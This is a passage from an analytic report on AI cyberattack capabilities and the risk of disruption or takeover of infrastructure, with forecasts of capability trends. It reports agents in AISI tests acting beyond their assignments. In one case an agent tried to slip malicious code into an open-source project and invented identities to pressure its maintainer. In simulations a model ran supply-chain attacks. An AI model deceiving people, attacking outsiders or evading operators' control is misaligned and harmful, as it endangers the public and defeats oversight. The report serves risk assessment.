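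AISI had a failure of its own soon afterwards. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a break-in. Agents targeted real people or organisations in ten of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, so dividing 19 by 122 would overstate how often this happened.

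In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it, so the agent did not show that it could get past one attentive person. AISI said it had not previously seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person. It knew of no harm from any of the 19 actions.

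These runs are limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, had deliberately given them internet access, and hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. Those conditions affect how often agents attack outsiders, but they matter less to whether an agent can succeed, since an attacker with an open-weight model could set up the same conditions.

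Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a publicity stunt. The Hugging Face attack is hard to explain that way, because the victim announced it before OpenAI had traced it to its agents. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, so it lacks that commercial motive. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, treats the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as related and raises the question of whether the leading developers have crossed a shared threshold of ability. They may well have, at least for attacks on software companies and open-source projects, but none of the known victims was a utility.

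### Simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. After a real incident, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would try such attacks. The tests were entirely simulated, but the results have circulated alongside the real cases, and their figures seem to contradict each other.

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes tests in which AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. AISI made it look as if internet access happened to be available, but other AI models produced the responses to Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach a real network. In some runs, Astra went outside its assignment and attacked imaginary open-source projects. It wrote malicious contributions, invented identities, or submitted useful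 code to gain a maintainer's trust before trying to get harmful code accepted.

| Figure for Astra | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time |
| 0.4% (2 of 500) | Runs with supply-chain attacks | AISI explicitly prohibited internet use |
| 12% (60 of 499) | Runs with supply-chain attacks | The instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed |
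| 29.2% | Completed supply-chain attacks | A later AISI result, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off; GPT-5.6 Sol completed 6.3% |

The last row comes from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), which reported AISI's results of 28 September.

A clear instruction explains the difference between 0.4% and 12%. OpenAI's 0% comes from another test and doesn't contradict either figure. The rise from 12% to 29.2% is harder to explain. The 29.2% counts only completed attacks, so on the same tasks it should be lower than a figure that includes attempts. Chance is also unlikely to explain the rise unless the later test was very small, because the 95% confidence interval for the 12% is roughly 10% to 15%. The tasks or the settings must have differed, and the missing filters may have contributed.

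Sol strayed more often than Astra in OpenAI's test but completed fewer attacks in AISI's. This could simply reflect a difference in skill, because a model has to be both willing and able to finish an attack. A weaker model may start just as many attacks but finish fewer.

These percentages don't measure Astra's chance of succeeding against a real project. Other models played the maintainers and the computers, and they may have been easier to fool than the person who rejected the malicious code in July. Astra also often recognised that it might be in a simulation. If that made it bolder, it would attack real projects less often than it did in the tests. Gooding works for Socket, which sells protection against malicious open-source code, but the 12% and 0.4% come from AISI's work, published in OpenAI's system card.

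### Physical disruption by December 2026

As of 2 December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system physically disrupting infrastructure. On that date, *Melder om det første cyberangrepet mot kritisk infrastruktur utført med KI-agenter* (Knudsen, 2026) still described the Swiss break-ins as the first attack on critical infrastructure by AI agents, and those break-ins affected IT systems.

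Several outages in the United States that autumn led to speculation about AI. Human Events mentions them alongside Google's warning about automated attacks but gives no evidence of a connection. Adevărul reports that US officials linked several recent outages to the rush to install software updates. These outages affected Microsoft services, air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency. AI may have contributed indirectly, because new models find flaws faster than administrators can safely repair them, but an outage caused by a hurried repair isn't an AI attack.

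The absence of a confirmed case is stronger evidence that no AI has taken over infrastructure than that none has helped disrupt it briefly. An AI that kept a power station's operators from controlling it would be hard to overlook. If someone ran an AI-written script that stopped a pump for an hour, the outage might be recorded as an ordinary hack, or as a contractor's mistake, which is what staff at the smaller Polish heating plant first suspected. If investigators traced one of the 2026 water outages to such a script, it would be the first confirmed physical disruption caused with AI's help, though a person would probably still have chosen the town and started the script.

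## Whether attacks on single sites could become widespread disruption

A town would manage if an AI-written script stopped its pumps for an hour, but people who worry about AI taking over infrastructure usually have a region or a country in mind. The sceptics' case is strongest at that scale, because hacking skill alone doesn't remove the obstacles to disrupting many sites at once.

### Why disruption tends to stay local

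Plants differ, and even neighboring utilities may have bought controllers from different manufacturers and hired different contractors to program them. An attacker who has worked out which number is the set point at one station has to start again at the next. In PLCBench, even GPT-5.5 was reliable with only about half of the combinations of controller and process.

Water systems also tend to fail separately. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and most share no pipes. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed controllers that month. If each controller belonged to a different system and all those systems had stopped, about 0.2% of the country's systems would have been out.

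Electricity grids are more connected. Operators keep spare capacity, and protective relays disconnect faulty sections, which helps explain why Poland's grid could have withstood the loss of 30 wind and solar farms. But a fault can also cascade. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the control room. The failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. That cascade was accidental, and to start one deliberately an attacker would need to know which lines were under strain. If Dragos is right about the failed second stage in Kyiv, such plans are easy to get wrong.

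Staff can often keep a service going by hand, as some utilities did during the July attacks, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a coordinated attack on more than 30 Minnesota systems over two days forced only one treatment plant offline, for a few hours. The FBI reported flooding and lost water pressure elsewhere, and lost pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

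Manual operation gets harder as the number of sites grows. A utility with 40 pumping stations and 12 technicians split across three shifts could staff only four stations around the clock.

A large campaign is also hard to hide. If each break-in has a 5% chance of being noticed and reported by an operator, an attacker who enters 100 sites has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice at all of them. After the first report, other utilities can change their passwords and disconnect their controllers. Of the abilities Irregular tested, evasion improved least between OpenAI's last two models.

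An AI acting for its own ends would also depend on people to supply its chips with electricity, cooling and spare parts. A long regional blackout would shut down the region's data centres once their backup generators ran out of fuel. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that an AI could keep control of a country's infrastructure, but it would not stop a person from using AI to cause a blackout, or an AI from causing one by mistake.

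### What separate sites share

Two water companies with different pumps may still use the same brand of firewall, the same cloud service and the same maintenance contractor. If the contractor can log in to 50 plants, an intruder who steals that login may be able to enter all 50. The Congressional Research Service warned in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (2024) that disruption may spread more widely when a few providers supply many organisations.

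In May 2023, attackers struck 16 Danish energy companies in a coordinated first wave and got into 11 through a flaw in one brand of firewall, according to The Record. Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure* quotes SektorCERT, a cybersecurity centre for the country's critical sectors, as saying that these firewalls were often the only barrier in front of the control systems. The companies had different equipment behind the firewalls, but that didn't keep the attackers out.

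The attackers also hit companies at the same moment, and SektorCERT pointed out that companies can't warn each other when they are all under attack at once, according to Proteus Cyber's *Denmark Hit With Largest Cyberattack On Record*. Further break-ins brought the total to 22 organisations within a few days, according to SecurityWeek.

Even so, nobody lost power. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure* reports that victims of the second wave disconnected from the internet and ran in "island mode", and that defenders stopped the attackers before they could affect critical services. The shared flaw gave the attackers a way into many companies, but they would still have had to learn how to operate the equipment in each one.

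### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

In June 2017 attackers hijacked the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to distribute NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread by itself inside a victim's network, using stolen passwords and known flaws in Windows. Companies far from Ukraine lost their computers because they had an office or a supplier there.

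After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost to the company at $250 million or more. Maersk's chairman said that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months. The company's volume of business fell by only 20% while it worked almost without IT, according to CIO Dive.

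The quick recovery depended on luck and outside help. Maersk rebuilt its network from an undamaged copy of its directory of user accounts, which it flew back from Lagos on the corporate jet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* reports that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM helped the company's technology staff, and that Maersk borrowed cloud engineers from companies that had escaped the attack. If an attack disabled a hundred large companies in one country, they would compete for the same helpers.

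### Seventy-eight minutes of a faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a larger outage by sending out an update that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and didn't affect Mac or Linux machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

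Withdrawing the update alone didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and accounts differ on how much work the repair took. According to a Congressional Research Service note (2024), most customers could restart a device and let it fetch a safe version. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) describes repeated manual restarts and file deletions on every affected device. According to CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), Microsoft also released a repair tool that ran from a USB drive, which someone had to plug in.

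More than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online by 24 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, and the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that the airline Delta put its loss at $500 million.

The power stayed on, and Stolworthy and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory found that no electric utility suffered a physical effect and few had IT problems. Grid operators from Texas to New York told Public Power Current they were running normally, although New England's operator had trouble with some internal systems. A commentary in Energy Central credits rules that require power companies to test updates before installing them, and adds that control centres have backups which staff must practise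 using every year.

The testing rules can't be the whole explanation. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program but gave them much less control over this kind of update. It later promised to give them more. Some utilities probably escaped because their control systems didn't run the software or couldn't reach the internet to download the update.

An attacker who controlled an update channel like CrowdStrike's could do more harm than the company's faulty update did, because CrowdStrike withdrew the update and helped its customers recover, while an attacker could wipe the disks. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both mainly hit office computers, and the services that depended most on those computers suffered most. The two incidents are evidence that a country's airlines and shipping could stop at the same time, but weaker evidence that its power stations could.

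### When studying a target becomes cheap

Differences between sites protect them because an attacker has to repeat laborious work for each one. If a human team needs six months to study a utility, it can prepare to attack only two a year. AI reduces the work needed for each site and lets an attacker study many sites at once.

AISI estimates that a long run on The Last Ones costs about $85. At that price, one attempt on each of 1,000 networks would cost $85,000, and ten attempts on each would cost $850,000. These figures don't include finding a way in or learning to control a plant, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, a state could easily afford it. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked on one operation and exchanged what they found.

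Even a thousand AI agents experimenting on live plants would have to wait for physical changes, such as water rising, and would risk discovery at every site. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but doesn't remove older problems, such as exposed equipment and systems that operators can't simply switch off.

AI may contribute most to widespread disruption by turning published flaws into working attacks. After exploit code for some of the flaws in the Danish firewalls became public on 30 May 2023, attempted attacks on Denmark's infrastructure rose sharply. If models can write such code from the patch alone, attackers don't have to wait for someone to publish it.

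### Expected successes at 100 sites

Shared flaws matter so much because independent attacks are unlikely to succeed at far more sites than average. Suppose an attacker tries 100 sites and has a 10% chance of success at each. The average number of successes is 10, and if the attempts are independent, the result will usually be close to that. The chance of capturing 20 or more sites is then about 0.2%, and the chance of capturing 50 is practically zero.

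Now suppose that all 100 sites depend on the same firewall, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in it. If the flaw works at every site, the attacker still captures 10 sites on average, but has a 90% chance of capturing none and a 10% chance of capturing all 100.

Real attackers would do a little worse, because exploiting a flaw rarely works at every target. In the first wave of the Danish attacks, it worked at 11 of 16 companies (69%).

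| Assumptions for 100 sites | Average number captured | Chance of capturing at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 10% success at each | 10 | Practically zero |
| Shared flaw, 10% chance of finding it, works everywhere | 10 | 10% |
| Shared flaw, 10% chance of finding it, 69% success at each site | 6.9 | 10% |
| Shared flaw already found, 69% success at each site | 69 | Over 99.9% |

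The 69% is probably too high for sites chosen at random, because the Danish attackers seemed to know in advance which companies had the vulnerable firewall.

An attacker can capture a site without stopping its service. In Minnesota, one treatment plant went offline after attacks on more than 30 systems, a rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who captured 69 sites would shut down about two plants. A more skilful attacker would presumably shut down more, because the July intruders used the same crude method everywhere. They changed addresses and passwords on exposed controllers so that operators could no longer monitor or control them.

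The scale of disruption also depends on how many sites are down at the same time. If an attacker stops 100 sites over 100 days and each recovers within a day, no more than one is out of service at a time on average. Stopping all 100 in the same hour would cause a regional crisis, and crews who would normally help their neighbours would be busy repairing their own sites. The attacker would have to prepare every site in advance and keep that access hidden until the chosen day, or use an exploit that needs little preparation. Volt Typhoon's long stay in American networks suggests that the first option is plausible.

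AI could therefore make widespread disruption more likely in two ways. It could increase the number of attacks on separate sites, which would raise the average number that succeed. It could also raise the chance of finding a flaw in a widely used product, which would make many sites more likely to fail together. The tests on browsers and operating systems suggest that models are quickly getting better at finding such flaws.

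### How long flaws stay open

Attackers can exploit a flaw shared by many sites until operators install the fix. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy a fix. That figure doesn't cover utilities, but they also have old equipment that they can't easily switch off.

If hospitals install a given fix at a steady rate with that average, 98% would still be exposed ten days after its release and 46% after a year. Cutting the average to 30 days would still leave 72% exposed after ten days. On 1 May 2023, SektorCERT issued an extraordinary warning to Danish energy companies to install the firewall update. The attack came ten days later, on 11 May, and at least 11 companies evidently hadn't installed it by then.

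A utility that installed every update within an hour would be better protected against attacks on published flaws, but it would also be more likely to install a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. Releasing updates to a few machines first reduces that risk, and after its outage CrowdStrike promised to do this.

### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have tried to give defenders their strongest models before attackers can use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives technology companies access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. VulnCheck has counted few confirmed repairs, which suggests that finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck.

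After a vendor fixes a flaw in its code, the plant also has to install the patch. Firefox updates itself on most computers within days, but a plant may wait until its next planned outage to update a controller. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw. A programme that finds thousands of flaws could therefore make browsers safer while exposing utilities, which patch slowly, to more published flaws than they can handle.

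OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for defenders who want to use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI announced in September that a small group of testers would get access first, followed by wider access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interfere with legitimate security work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards help preserve the defenders' lead, but they don't cover open-weight models.

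Small utilities often lack the staff to use such a model. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by October the White House, AI companies and security organisations had started programmes to lower these utilities' costs. For example, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute set up a foundation for American utilities. The programmes were only weeks old, so their results aren't yet known.

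Earlier attempts to require better security have struggled. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities take basic precautions, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for stricter oversight and more funding has grown since the water attacks.

The most useful precautions against attacks like July's don't need AI. US agencies told utilities to take controllers off the public internet, change default passwords, and route remote access through a protected gateway. An intruder would then have to get in through the office network or a contractor, which is slower and gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. These measures also work against flaws nobody has found yet.

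### Whether attack or defence gains more

Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, partly because mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again or move to another target. But if a defender's AI system wrongly blocks a command, it may interrupt the service it was supposed to protect, so people have to check its work. Both sides can also use the same tools, so a model that helps a vendor find a flaw can help a criminal find it too.

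Attackers and defenders may also find different flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find. Defenders find and repair 90, and an attacker independently finds ten. The attacker still has a 67% chance of having found at least one unrepaired flaw.

The calculation is much less worrying if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both sides will then tend to find the same ones. The more their findings overlap, the more a head start helps defenders. There is some evidence of overlap. AISLE's cheap models recognised flaws that Mythos Preview had found, although they had help, and Anthropic's ledger includes flaws that other people also found.

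Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders are more likely than attackers to find flaws first, and Guo and colleagues accept that this could be true in the long run. Large organisations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and software designers can rule out whole classes of flaws from the start. As the easy flaws disappear, each new one is harder to find.

The defenders' case is persuasive for a browser or a cloud service, which one company can repair for everybody within days. It is weaker for a small water utility with 15-year-old controllers and no security staff. The utility can benefit from AI-made repairs only if its vendor produces them and somebody installs them. Until then, its best protection is to keep the controllers out of attackers' reach and have enough people who can run the pumps by hand.

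## Estimating when the missing capabilities will arrive

The time small utilities have to protect their controllers depends partly on how soon AI gets good at things it still does badly, such as evading defenders or keeping control of a machine whose owner wants it back. Nobody has a trend line for those abilities, but evaluators have one for hacking tasks in general, and many forecasts of when AI attacks will come start from it.

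### Measuring a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI measures it with self-contained hacking tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a compiled program behaves. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

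Longer tasks are usually harder, so a model's success rate tends to fall as the human time rises. METR, whose method AISI borrowed, fits a curve to that decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model completes half of hour-long tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its time horizon is an hour at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

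Evaluators estimate the doubling time by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. If the horizon grows from 15 minutes to an hour in ten months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens and tasks similar to AISI's own. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

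### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months. Its first trends report, which used a 50% success rate, described a rise from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. It also said readers shouldn't treat the report as a forecast.

By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, at 80% success. This estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The different starting point probably explains part of the change. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

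In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, a forecasting group, reached 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The METR-based and AI Futures estimates count as one check on AISI's hacking results, because both concern METR-style software horizons.

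The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, but a model that could solve only 60% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all of six chosen at random. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how quickly reliability falls on longer tasks. None of the tasks tests a model against defenders who respond.

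The token limit also complicates the trend, because a horizon measured under it understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. AISI chose a low limit of 2.5 million tokens because success rates without a limit were too high to calculate a horizon at all. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

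The limit could also make progress look faster than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve hacking tasks with fewer tokens. A model that needs fewer tokens will complete more tasks within the limit, even if it has learned nothing that would help with harder ones. Efficiency explains only part of the progress, though, because newer models also solved tasks that older ones couldn't solve with higher token limits, and most of that improvement was on the hardest tasks.

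### A date that arrived early

Suppose someone had used the 4.7-month trend to predict when models would reach an eight-hour horizon. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months each, they would take about 23 months from September 2025, until the end of August 2027. The eight-month trend gives January 2029.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of AISI's tasks of that length by spring 2026, more than a year before the earlier date. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks every time within the token limit, and solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

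The starting point makes the miss look somewhat worse than it was. AISI didn't consider Sonnet 4.5 one of the leading models for hacking at its release, so the longest horizon in September 2025 was probably more than 16 minutes. Even from 32 minutes, though, the trend would have predicted April 2027, about a year late.

Both trends therefore underestimated progress, though this is based on only six tasks. They could also overestimate it. AISI fitted its curve to a small number of models, and the curve was far off within seven months, so it is a poor basis for predicting a particular month two years ahead.

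### Zero Energy

AISI's experts also expected slower progress. They spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had done so.

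GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that technical problems stopped the 12th. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time.

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and didn't find a complete route. The network encrypted or signed its internal traffic, ran automated protection on its computers and kept a separate workstation for administrators. The models had to obtain a reusable login for the administrator of the network's research section. They devised experiments and built their own tools to get it, which AISI hadn't seen models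 do on earlier ranges.

The test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The prediction might have held longer on the network as designed. Still, the mistake gave the models no passwords, and on a network with no planted route, Astra succeeded every time while Sol failed.

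GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost both fell by more than 60% between models released about ten weeks apart. The completion rate does not reflect this improvement, because it was already 100% for both models.

GPT-6 Astra had been available to some customers since September, so AISI's prediction was already wrong about three months before the public found out. Tests take time to build, run and publish, so estimates based on published results will date AI's abilities somewhat too late.

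AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI currently sees "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". That is a reason not to count on a slowdown, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration can last.

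Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves. Zero Energy had no industrial equipment, so it provides no evidence about attacks on pumps and breakers.

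### A campaign of 1,000 expert hours

Preparing a serious attack on infrastructure takes much longer than eight hours. The attackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, for example, prepared for more than six months. This section uses 1,000 hours of expert work, or about half a year for one person, as a rough stand-in for a modest campaign.

The calculation also needs a starting point. Suppose that the best models had a horizon of 12 hours in May 2026. That figure is the length of the longest task in the suite, not a horizon that AISI measured, and the true horizon could have been well above or below it.

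Getting from 12 hours to 1,000 takes 6.4 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates, and those for a campaign ten times as large.

| Doubling time | 1,000 expert hours | 10,000 expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | August 2029 |
| 4.7 months | Late 2028 | March 2030 |
| 8 months | Mid-2030 | Late 2032 |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the size of the campaign. Making the campaign ten times as much work delays the dates by only 13 to 27 months, because the horizon grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings. An error in the starting point has a limited effect for the same reason. If the true horizon in May 2026 was three hours, every date would be two doublings later, or 8 to 16 months.

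Money probably wouldn't prevent such a run. AISI found that a task taking a human expert a week needs billions of tokens, so 25 weeks of work would need at least 25 billion. That would cost about $57,000 at the price implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run. Time is a more serious constraint. A single agent working at the speed of that run would need about seven months, which is longer than the human expert would take. An attacker in a hurry would have to divide the work among many agents.

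Dividing the work could also bring the dates forward, because an attacker might not need to wait for a model with a 1,000-hour horizon. A 1,000-hour campaign consists of about 83 pieces of 12 hours each. A model with an 80% chance of completing each piece would almost never complete all 83 in a row. But if it could recognise a failure and try each piece up to three times, its chance per piece would rise to 99.2%, and its chance of finishing the campaign to about 51%. This calculation makes the generous assumptions that the attempts are independent, that no failure alerts the victim and that somebody has split the campaign into the right pieces.

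### What the horizon leaves out

Neither calculation forecasts infrastructure takeover. AISI describes its exponential curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and applying that curve to infrastructure means extrapolating much further, because it is based on hacking tasks.

A task's difficulty depends on more than how many hours it would take a human. AISI's tasks are self-contained, and the model can practise on a system that nobody else is using. A 1,000-hour campaign against a power company would include waiting for staff to log in, guessing what an unfamiliar signal controls, and staying unnoticed for weeks. A model with a long horizon on self-contained tasks might be much worse at these.

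There are also too few measurements of the abilities needed for takeover to calculate a doubling time. Irregular has published evasion scores for two neighbouring models, and the scores differ by one percentage point. If that were a trend, evasion would hardly improve for decades, which is as hard to believe as a takeover date calculated from capture-the-flag puzzles. PLCBench is the one careful test of agents' ability to control a physical process through real controllers, and nobody has repeated it with the Astra models. No published test has measured how long an AI can keep control of a system while its operators try to recover it.

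A better model would not remove all of the delay, because an intruder would still have to wait for physical processes, such as a tank filling. The calculation also assumes that infrastructure will stay the same, although utilities can disconnect equipment before 2028.

These omissions mostly push the date for takeover later than the table suggests. They matter much less for brief disruption, because human attackers have stopped services with a few hours' work and a default password. An AI would not need a 1,000-hour horizon to do the same, so the first AI-caused outage could happen sooner than the table suggests.

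### What forecasters predict

Few published forecasts cover AI attacks on infrastructure. The closest are from the NCSC. Its May 2025 *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already fallen to days. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reported that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years.

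The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 went further. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises it as saying that British infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks in the next two years, probably from hostile states. In British intelligence assessments, "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40 to 50% and "likely" means 55 to 75%. If both NCSC statements use that scale, the NCSC now gives a more serious event a higher probability.

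That forecast could come true without causing a power cut. The attacks the NCSC expects may fail or stay within office networks, and "AI-powered" doesn't mean that AI acts alone. The attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators would already fit the forecast if they had happened in Britain.

Better-known forecasts concern general AI. In July 2026, Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's predictions, had about 1,800 forecasters on its question about "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 on its question about the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). FRI asked them about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance that most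 of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. The dates below assume this happens.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC annual report, 2026 | Repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure | Likely within two years |
| Haigh, NCSC | Open-weight models with the ability shown on Zero Energy | During 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
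| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| FRI, superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work | 2047 |
| FRI, experts | The same | 2050 |

The dates span more than 20 years partly because they refer to very different events. FRI's standard is far higher than a break-in requires, since an intruder doesn't need to excel at law or accounting. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a system that met the standard might still be unable to hold a power station against people who can walk into the control room. A forecast date for general AI is therefore too late for estimating when disruption becomes possible, and could be too early for takeover.

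AI Futures' forecasts also focus on general progress, mainly when AI will automate coding and AI research. If AI speeds up its own development, the doubling times above could shorten again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written for governments by a panel of experts, considers a slowdown, steady progress and sharp acceleration all plausible up to 2030 and gives no single date.

The NCSC's forecasts are the most useful for estimating when AI will break into infrastructure operators by itself, because they concern events that someone could check. None of the forecasts gives a date for an AI system taking over infrastructure and keeping control of it.

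### Could the answer be "never"?

Some sceptics think that no AI will ever take over infrastructure. To establish that, they would have to identify an obstacle that better AI couldn't remove. A long wait or a list of today's failures wouldn't be enough.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that language models have such a limit. He called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that small mistakes add up because a model produces its output piece by piece. If an agent had a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, it would complete 1,000 steps without one only about 0.004% of the time.

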